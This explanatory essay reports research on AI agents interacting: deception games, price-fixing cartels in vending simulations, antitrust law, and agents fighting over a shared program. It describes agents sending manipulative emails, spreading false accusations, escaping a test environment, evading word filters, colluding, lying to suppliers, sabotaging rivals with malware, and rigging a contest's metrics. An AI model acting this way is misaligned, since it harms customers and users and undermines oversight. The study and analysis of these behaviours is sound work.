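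The length of an encounter also mattered in *So Long Sucker*, a January 2026 experiment with a game that nobody can win without betraying an ally. Four models from different companies played 162 games. Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9 per cent of the short games and 90 per cent of the long ones, compared with 67 and 10 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Winning takes more than deceit, but a short test could clearly mislead people about which model to worry about.

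### Lies and rumours outside scripted tests

Agents with email, lasting memory and shared chat rooms can influence each other in less predictable ways. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make such agents misbehave. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a rule document that the researcher could still edit, then added harmful instructions. The agent sent manipulative emails to a second agent to try to make it shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. In a later test, a researcher posing as an agent's owner told it to spread a false accusation about a person, and the agent sent the accusation to its email contacts.

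Agents also affected how well others protected themselves. Two agents correctly dismissed an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's account. But they checked by asking that same account, which the thief would have controlled if the theft had been real, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. In a better case, one agent warned another that a researcher was fishing for information, and the second promised to be more careful, though the team found no record of the promise in the second agent's memory files. We can't tell from these cases how often such things happen.

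An agent can even mistake a peer's message for permission. Robinson and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and communicated through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside the test. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

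Models can also deceive each other on purpose. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which 12 agents from several companies built a computer game together, while a daily dice roll secretly made some of them saboteurs, who had to hide references to eggs in it. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the others' word filters by drawing an egg shape. It and Sonnet 4.5 went undetected, while the group caught four other models. The group also voted unanimously to throw out GPT-5, which was never a saboteur, after DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to see the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. There were too few rounds to rank the models.

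Language models may already be better than people at deception in games like Mafia. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared 35 Mafia games between AI agents with games between humans and found the AI deceivers consistently harder to detect.

### What a gullible agent costs its principal

An agent that others can fool represents its user poorly, even if it reasons well on its own. In Robinson and colleagues' shopping tasks, which used real listings and real scams, malicious advice cut the models' success rate by 46 percentage points. High scores without an adviser did not predict high scores with a malicious one. So Ana can't tell much about her agent's safety from how well it shops when nobody is trying to mislead it.

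If Ana responds by making her agent suspicious of everything, she and Ben can both lose. Suppose she would pay up to $100 for his bicycle if it has new brakes and up to $50 if it doesn't, and he wants at least $60. The brakes are new and Ben's agent truthfully says so, but Ana's agent ignores the claim and offers at most $50. The sale fails, and Ana and Ben miss out on a combined gain of $40. Ana may never learn that the claim was true.

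People often avoid this choice by using past dealings to decide which sources to trust more. Most of these experiments gave agents little chance to do that, and a liar had no reputation to lose. Agents in a lasting market might behave better, or at least find it harder to lie twice. But relying on past performance can also mislead agents. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), agents judged their peers this way, and their answers were much more accurate when they identified the reliable peer than when they trusted the wrong one. A patient liar could also build a good record through honest deals on a dozen cheap bicycles, then cheat Ana on a car.

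## Do AI agents fix prices together, and who pays?

Agents that expect to keep dealing with each other have more reason to keep their promises. This helps Ana if a seller's agent has promised her new brakes, but hurts her if the sellers' agents have promised each other to charge at least $95.

### When a price agreement holds

Suppose *n* shops sell the same bicycle lock, which costs each shop $10. Every week 100 buyers want one lock each, will pay up to $20, and go to the cheapest shop. Shops that tie for the lowest price share the buyers equally. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the shops competed only once, the price would fall to about $10, because at any higher price a shop could win every buyer by charging a cent less. Each buyer would then pay about $10 less than the most they were willing to pay, which adds up to about $1,000 for all 100 buyers.

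Now suppose the shops' agents agree to charge $20. Together they make $1,000 a week, which is 1,000/*n* each. An agent that charges $19.99 instead serves all 100 buyers and makes almost $1,000 that week. If the others respond by charging $10 for ever, as under grim trigger, it makes nothing afterwards. With *δ* again standing for the value of a dollar next week relative to a dollar today, the agreement holds if

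(1,000/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1,000,

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Number of shops | Each shop's weekly profit at $20 | Lowest *δ* at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | 0.5 |
| 3 | $333 | 0.67 |
| 8 | $125 | 0.875 |

At *δ* = 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth $1,667 to each of three shops, which is more than the $1,000 a shop would get by cheating, so none gains by cheating. With eight shops, keeping the agreement is worth only $625 to each, so it collapses because cheating is more profitable.

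The condition does not depend on the agreed price, because a higher price raises the rewards for cheating and for keeping the agreement in the same proportion. Shops patient enough to hold the price at $12 can therefore also hold it at $20.

The agreement is much easier to sustain when shops change prices often, because *δ* depends on the wait until the next price change. If a dollar in a year's time is worth 90 cents today and shops change their prices once a year, *δ* is 0.9 and the agreement can hold among at most ten shops. If they change prices daily, *δ* is about 0.9997 and it can hold among more than 3,000. When software checks rivals' prices every day, a shop that breaks the agreement has very little time to profit.

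Shops that meet the threshold may still fail to collude, because they have to settle on a higher price and trust each other to charge it. That is hard for thousands of shops, however patient they are.

In this example the buyers lose $1,000 a week and the shops gain all of it. Usually some of the loss benefits nobody. Suppose the most that each buyer would pay is spread evenly between $10 and $20. The most profitable joint price is then $15, at which half the buyers don't buy a lock. Compared with a price of $10, buyers lose $375 a week and the shops gain $250. Nobody gains the other $125, which is lost because people who valued a lock at more than it cost went without one.

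### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists worried about pricing software well before language models could run a shop. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much long-run profit each action brings. The algorithms could see recent prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. With two sellers, profits typically ended up about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three sellers the figure was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

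The algorithms had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the old level over several rounds. This is important evidence of collusion, because high prices alone might only mean that the algorithms had not yet learned to compete.

The main objection is that this learning is too slow for a real shop. It took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be decades at one price change an hour. A seller would also have to accept almost random prices for a long time while the software experimented. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the algorithm's workings in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

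Evidence from a real market, however, suggests that pricing software can weaken competition. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations shared a local market, their margins rose only if both had adopted it. A simple gain in efficiency fits this pattern less well, because it should have helped a lone adopter too. But the team could not see what the software was doing, and had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how they set prices.

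The objection about speed doesn't apply to language models, because their training already covers price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano's and keep written notes for themselves. The prompts set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion, but the agents still settled on prices well above the competitive level.

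Harmless-looking phrases in the prompt changed the prices that agents set. Agents charged less than the others if their prompt reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units, but they still charged more than the competitive price. The agents that charged most wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars, and the researchers found that this concern helped to keep prices up. A shopkeeper who asks an agent to "protect long-run profits" could therefore get collusion without wanting or knowing it.

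Later experiments have mostly confirmed that language models can collude, though they don't always do so. In Yao and colleagues' production game, two Gemini agents colluded, but larger groups that could see only the total output did not.

### Anthropic's pricing game

Sellers in most online shops can see each other's prices, and some can also talk in private. Anthropic tested both situations in August 2026. Three to eight agents competed in a Bertrand game. Each was told to maximise its own profit, and each paid a wholesale price of 10.

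With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would cover which niche. Dividing up customers is also collusion, because a seller with a niche to itself has no rival to undercut it. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed every way for the agents to communicate directly. They still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed the prices.

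Agents can coordinate largely through public prices instead of private messages. Suppose three shops charge $20 for the lock and one considers cutting its price to $19. If the others will match the cut at once, the shop wins no new buyers and loses about $33 a week. The agents can therefore keep the price at $20 without any of them proposing it, as long as each expects the others to match a cut.

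Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed floor, though, because sellers with identical costs who were competing hard would also match exactly, at a price just above 10. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion, but its description of the game does not give the prices, so it is unclear how much customers would have lost.

Anthropic blames the agents' similarity, which it thinks can make ordinary competition disappear. An agent that reasons like its rivals has less to gain from cutting its price if they are all likely to cut theirs at once. But similarity can also break a cartel. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all cheated at the same time. If sellers' agents did the same, customers would benefit.

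### A year of vending machines

The fullest record of cartels among AI agents comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents behave over long periods. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scores it only on its bank balance after a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and handle refund requests.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers in the arena almost always pick the cheapest option, much like the buyers of locks. One prompt in *Andon Labs*, a digest of tests on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, told the agents that only the most profitable would continue operating and that "the others will be shut down".

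#### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, organised a cartel with its three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to the fan site Claude World, they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to control a rival's prices without its consent. It turned the rival into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply unless it could dictate the rival's prices. The rival's customers would pay higher prices, just as they would under a cartel.

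Opus 4.8, tested in May, still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models. In one run, it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened price wars against agents that did not keep to the agreed price. When it turned down a cartel, it reasoned mostly about the risk of punishment, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on grounds of ethics and integrity.

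Fear of punishment protects customers only where punishment is likely. In the 34 per cent case, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it, decided that the simulation's rules did not forbid coordination, and coordinated.

In June, Claude Fable 5 played five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished last, possibly because a seller outside the cartel can undercut the agreed price and take the members' customers.

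Andon Labs then ran 24 more games in a related business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. That explains only part of the difference, because Fable 5's emails were also more than twice as likely to propose coordination.

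Early in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It sometimes excused its conduct by saying that the customers were not real. This makes the results harder to apply to real shops, where an agent might behave better, though it might also mistake a real shop for a simulation.

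#### Opus 5 and the wrong figure

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

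TechRepublic also writes that Opus 5 ended a year of competition with a record $11,182, but Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that this was the model's average when it ran a machine alone. In the arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, so headlines that said it won by colluding were wrong to say it won. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400 and Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed.

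The table compares average final balances for the models with both scores. The first two competed in July and the other three in September.

| Model | Alone | In the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All five made less money when they had neighbours, whether or not those neighbours colluded. Even when it formed cartels, Opus 5 earned far less than it did alone.

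None of the three models in the September round colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times over its four games and rejected it every time. Two months earlier, Opus 5 had taken part in a cartel in every game. A new version can behave very differently from the last, probably in part because of changes in training. The September sellers ended up with about $26,600 between them, compared with $17,600 for the July sellers. This shows that capable sellers can do well in the arena without a cartel, but not that honest pricing earns more, because the two rounds had different models.

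Opus 5.5 still lied in other ways. It told one supplier that a previous distributor had charged certain prices, but it had made those up by multiplying the real prices by about 0.79. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refunds and Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, so customers can lose money even when an agent doesn't fix prices.

### Does it help customers when colluders cheat?

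Cartels have always had members who undercut the agreed price, and GPT-5.6 Sol did this in the July round. Sol and its two rivals were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

Sol had an incentive to undercut the other two sellers by a cent. If the three had shared the customers equally at $2.15, each would have made 65 cents for every three bottles sold. By selling all three bottles at $2.14, Sol would have made $1.92. Sizov (2026) recounts in the Ukrainian report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus 5's water sales did fall to zero overnight.

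Customers paid $2.14 a bottle, one cent less than the floor price but still 64 cents more than the bottle cost the seller. A cheat needs to undercut its partners only slightly, so cheating does little for customers unless it starts a price war.

Here the price war was slow to start. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, because the conduct was competitive rather than fraudulent. It then matched Sol's price of $2.14. Although Sol had broken the agreement first, it complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. Management sent the same automatic reply to every complaint and never intervened.

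Even a real price war may bring buyers only temporary relief. Suppose the shops selling locks hold the price at $20 for eight weeks, fight for two weeks at $10, and then return to $20. Over those ten weeks, buyers lose an average of $800 a week, compared with $1,000 if the price had stayed at $20 and nothing if it had stayed at $10. The July agents broke 14 truces in six games, or more than two per game, so they probably often made new agreements after breaking old ones.

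The fear of a price war also holds a cartel together. Opus 4.8 used that fear when it warned that one rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". If a price war does bankrupt a seller, customers get low prices for a while and then face a market with fewer sellers, which makes collusion easier. In the lock example, going from eight shops to three lowers the patience needed for collusion from 0.875 to 0.67.

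Customers have other reasons not to rely on sellers being dishonest with one another. Faster price changes reduce what a seller gains by cheating. Readable code and binding commitments would let Ana and Ben exchange a bicycle safely, but they would also let every shop's agent prove that it will never undercut the others. An agent that breaks its word to a rival may treat customers no better. In its six July games, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still made more money.

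An agent that refuses to join a cartel helps buyers far more than one that joins and then cheats. If one of three shops keeps charging close to $10, the other two cannot hold the price at $20. Of the agents in the arena, GPT-5.5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September came closest to doing this, at least in turning down agreements.

### What antitrust law covers

US and EU law distinguish between agreeing on a price and arriving at the same price independently. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement, by watching and responding to competitors. This is generally lawful, even though buyers lose just as much.

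#### The United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and agreeing to fix prices can be a crime. Using software does not make such an agreement legal. It is harder to decide whether sellers have made an agreement when they merely use the same software.

In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents. It alleged that landlords were feeding private data into the software and receiving recommendations based on their competitors' data. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and to train its software only on private data at least 12 months old. The settlement limits the sharing of private data but still lets landlords use pricing software.

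Courts have been reluctant to hold companies liable for using the same pricing software when they neither share confidential data nor agree with one another. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and by the appeal the customers suing had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use it.

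Some states have passed stricter laws. Since January 2026, California has banned using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. It has also made such cases easier to get past the first stage in court. The definition of a common pricing algorithm covers technology that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Read broadly, it might include a language model that two competing shops both rent, but the first ban would still apply only if there were an agreement. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents between landlords, even when a landlord acts recklessly rather than knowingly.

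#### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from making agreements that restrict competition. It also forbids "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing but do not make a full agreement. The second ban covers some conduct that would be harder to prove as an agreement.

The leading case on software is *Eturas*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts at 3 per cent, and then changed the system to do so. The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or produced other evidence to rebut the presumption. The fact that the operator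 had sent the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company cannot escape liability by blaming its algorithm. The guidelines compare the algorithm to an employee or an outside consultant working under the company's direction. But companies and their software are still allowed to adapt intelligently to what competitors do.

#### Applying the law to agents

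If employees had sent the emails that set the $2.15 floor, they would have made an ordinary price-fixing agreement. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company would struggle to excuse the same emails by saying that an AI wrote them. US law is less settled, since the main cases concern people who chose to use pricing software, not agents that made an agreement without their principals' knowledge. A company can also face legal action over a proposal that gets no reply, because the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that merely invited a competitor to fix prices.

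It is much harder to apply competition law to the price matching in Anthropic's second experiment, because each agent read a public board and chose its own price, which both legal systems generally allow. Three shops that kept the lock at $20 this way would take the same $1,000 a week from buyers as three that had agreed on the price by email.

An agent that knows antitrust law could learn to stay within it. NeuronFeed reports one case in which Fable 5 answered an invitation to join a cartel with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices". At the same time, it privately planned to match its competitors' prices, which may be legal without an agreement.

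Antitrust authorities can make use of the distrust inside cartels. In both the US and the EU, the first member to confess can escape punishment by the authorities, so each member has a reason to report the others before they report it. Sol was willing to complain about a partner in its own cartel, but Opus 5 was not. This difference had no effect in the arena because management ignored every report.

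## What happens when AI agents are given conflicting instructions?

Sellers' agents can agree on a high price because it suits all of them, but some agents have instructions that can't all be followed. If Ana tells her agent to have a shared bicycle painted red and Ben tells his to have it painted blue, at most one of them can get what they asked for. The agents might keep having it repainted, one might lock the other out of the shed, or they might settle on a colour between themselves. They could also stop and ask Ana and Ben.

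### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of the same problem in software, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same Python program on a shared computer. One had to move it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

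Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, when they were only following their own instructions. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' work, and disguised their own software as a rival's or as harmless maintenance. Anthropic describes some of the code they wrote as self-replicating malware.

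Some agents saw the harm in this. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and noted that this could hurt "real colleagues". But it also thought an endless fight would leave the program unusable for everyone. If all three agents reason this way, each has an argument for removing the others' access first.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A fight ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

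| Model | How its episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, with some truces after a lockout |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest rate of truces |
| Mythos 5 | 98% truces, some of them after a lockout |

The ranking of Sonnet 5 comes from *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on Anthropic's charts.

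When conflicts ended passively, they ended peacefully, but the most stubborn agent won. An agent that refuses to escalate protects the shared computer, but its user loses to the user whose agent kept fighting.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes, removed their harmful programs, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had not.

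Other truces were less equal. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace. The 98 per cent figure includes these truces because it reflects only the final result. An agent that has locked out its rivals negotiates from a very strong position, since it keeps the whole program if the talks fail. The others may then accept terms they would have refused before the lockout.

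The figure also doesn't measure how often such fights would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic gave the agents incompatible tasks and enough control over the shared computer to lock each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that both conditions rarely hold at once outside a test. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, calls conflict a foreseeable outcome of such a set-up. In the same article, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler warns that two agents could cause a security incident just because neither understands the other's purpose or authority. Two colleagues who each run an agent could easily create that situation by accident.

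### A contest that two users lost

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents arranged a contest to compare how well the program performed in each language, and the winner kept the program. The losers accepted the result even though nothing enforced it.

The agent working in Rust expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and planned to choose measures that looked neutral but probably favoured Rust. It also reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents then gave up the program and their users' instructions.

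Hiding the reason for choosing a criterion comes close to manipulation. But the losing agents were copies of the same model and probably knew as well as the Rust agent did that Rust programs tend to run fast. They may have accepted a contest they expected to lose because the alternative was more fighting.

Whether the contest counts as cooperation depends on whose interests are considered. Suppose each user values the program at 10 points if it ends up in the language they asked for, 6 if it stays in Python, 2 if it ends up in a language someone else asked for, and 0 if the fighting makes it unusable.

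| Outcome | Rust user | Go user | TypeScript user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fight continues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust wins the contest | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| The program stays in Python | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Every user does better with the contest than with the fight, so the losing agents could say they served their users by conceding. But with these numbers, two of the three users would rather have left the program alone. If Python were worth only 1 point to each of them, all three would prefer the contest. Only the users knew which numbers were right.

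Performance may also have been the wrong thing to measure. A fast program in another language is of little use to a user whose staff write only TypeScript and cannot maintain it.

The agents were therefore cooperating with one another in the contest, but two of them were no longer acting for their principals. *The Agents Called a Truce* likewise concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed. In the better truces, the agents stopped fighting and asked a person to decide. That may take longer than a contest, but it lets the users consider options that no agent had permission to choose.

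### When requests compete but a compromise exists

Most people whose agents meet will not have such incompatible aims. They are more likely to want part of the same limited resource, such as a budget or a calendar, and some way of dividing it would suit the group reasonably well. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied whether agents find it. The project, part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, covered 77 scenarios with simulated users in four settings:

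- Researchers' agents shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs.
- Programmers' agents needed to get fixes through one testing queue before a software release.
- Patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Personal assistants placed a shared food order or booked a trip for 4, 8 or 16 people.

The team tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in each setting. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a group of agents that each served one user and could message one another. The table shows the results for the two Claude models in the first three settings. The clinic's score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a slot in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one. The other scores are percentages of the best achievable result.

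| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one group member made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents.

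#### Why the groups did worse

Agents can waste a shared computing budget even when each makes a sensible choice. In one scenario, four users had jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, but the budget was 100 million. In a simpler case, four jobs need 50 units each and the budget is 100. A coordinator can finish two jobs. If four agents each start their own job and the budget is split evenly, each job gets 25 units and none is finished. Paliskara and colleagues found that spending on unfinished work was especially strongly associated with the low scores of larger teams.

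Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent.

The group orders failed for a different reason. The agent placing the order could check out before the request reached it. The request had almost always been sent, but the agent had received it by checkout in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Orders met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the agent had received it, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it had not.

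At the clinic, agents often had the facts but failed to act on them. Opus 5's agents tended to offer an urgent patient a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end in 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 failed the patient.

Letting agents message each other did not always improve results. Without messages, teams sharing a computing budget reached only 7 per cent of the best result with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, where all the agents could read the same patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent).

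#### Overriding others and making things up

The agents also mistreated one another's users, although nobody had told them to. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually had higher total scores than others in the same scenario, but the total doesn't measure how users feel when a stranger's agent cancels their work.

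In the group orders, at least one agent changed the order against the special request in 65 to 77 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. Agents made unsupported claims about a person in 58 per cent of Opus 5 episodes and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5 episodes. Claude models judged what counted as consent or fabrication, and the researchers did not check those judgements against human ones. They also could not show that overriding requests or making up claims caused the poor results.

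#### Which fixes worked

The remedies depended on the setting. For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Claude teams with a lead always beat those without one. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, though teams of sixteen did not.

A leader's title alone may do little. In a separate Anthropic experiment, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, and naming one of them chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the chief executive's lack of real power. That cannot be the full explanation, because even leads who could only give advice improved the budget teams. It probably also helped to know which work mattered most.

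Results from the release queue support this. Once Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order of priorities, they did about as well without a lead as with one. Teams of both Claude models reached 97 per cent of the best result when they had the priorities, a lead and an early decision to drop the last fix. However, the researchers ran only five episodes per scenario.

Three instructions raised the success rate at the clinic to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. Agents had to find urgent patients a same-day slot, act on information relayed by somebody else, and make the booking before the call ended. Both teams then beat their coordinators, but the coordinators had been scored without these instructions, so some of the gain may come from better advice rather than better teamwork.

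When the researchers reran failed group-order episodes without changes, 45.5 per cent of the Opus 5 ones succeeded. Allowing only a lead to check out worked no better than rerunning the episodes unchanged. Blocking checkout with unread messages raised the success rate to 73.1 per cent for Opus 5, and from 30.3 to 62.3 per cent for Sonnet 5.

Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios, all except those about the release queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. It is expensive to use because running each scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

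Despite these results, sharing one agent is not always wise, because that agent has to decide whose job goes unfinished, and whoever controls it can favour some users over others. Ana would be unwise to let Ben's agent also represent her when she buys his bicycle. Sharing makes more sense for a group of friends ordering dinner.

### Do more capable models coordinate better?

In the turf war, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often fought until time ran out, while Mythos 5 nearly always made peace. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were also far better than other groups at using facts that only one member knew.

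Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination doesn't naturally follow from making agents more intelligent or from aligning each one separately. It points out that Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so their skill also let them use force sooner. Sonnet 5's high truce rate also supports the conclusion, as does the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The more capable of those two was no better at reaching truces, according to the commentary on Anthropic's charts.

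The fantasy game gives another reason for caution. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of the files other agents were working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their work accepted. Working in separate files is a reasonable way to avoid friction, but it would not have helped in the turf war, where there was only one program.

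*Worse Together* shows no steady trend either. With separate agents, Opus 5 kept 47 per cent of its coordinator's score in the budget setting, while the smaller Sonnet 5 kept 38 per cent. Opus 5 also kept more in the release queue (88 against 84 per cent), but less at the clinic (84 against 88 per cent).

Working in teams can make AI agents less safe as well as less effective. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks that included software for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The safety gap between single agents and teams did not clearly shrink or grow with capability. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. Much of the problem was that no agent took responsibility. Agents in teams checked less often for dangers to the whole system, and were more likely to ignore or explain away those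 that came up. Asking them to criticise each other's work did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls such safety properties non-compositional, meaning that a group can lack them even when all its members have them.

Newer models can work in teams without conflict between users, but the benefit may be small. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score.

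Capability probably helps agents recognize that a rival has its own instructions and find a way to end the conflict. But it cannot fully explain Mythos 5's truces, because companies also change how they train their models between versions. A truce rate also measures only whether the agents stop fighting, and the model with the highest rate was the one whose agents settled their users' dispute by contest without asking the users.

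People may face similar difficulties when they work with these agents directly. *CooperBench* (2026), which found that coding agents did much worse together than one agent with the same workload, suggests that working with people and working with other agents require the same abilities. If so, an agent that acts before it reads its messages would also be hard for a person to share a task with. But in the contest, the Mythos 5 agents reached an agreement with each other while two of their three users lost what they had asked for, which suggests that agents can cooperate with each other and still fail their users.

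## Does competition favour exploitative or cooperative AIs?

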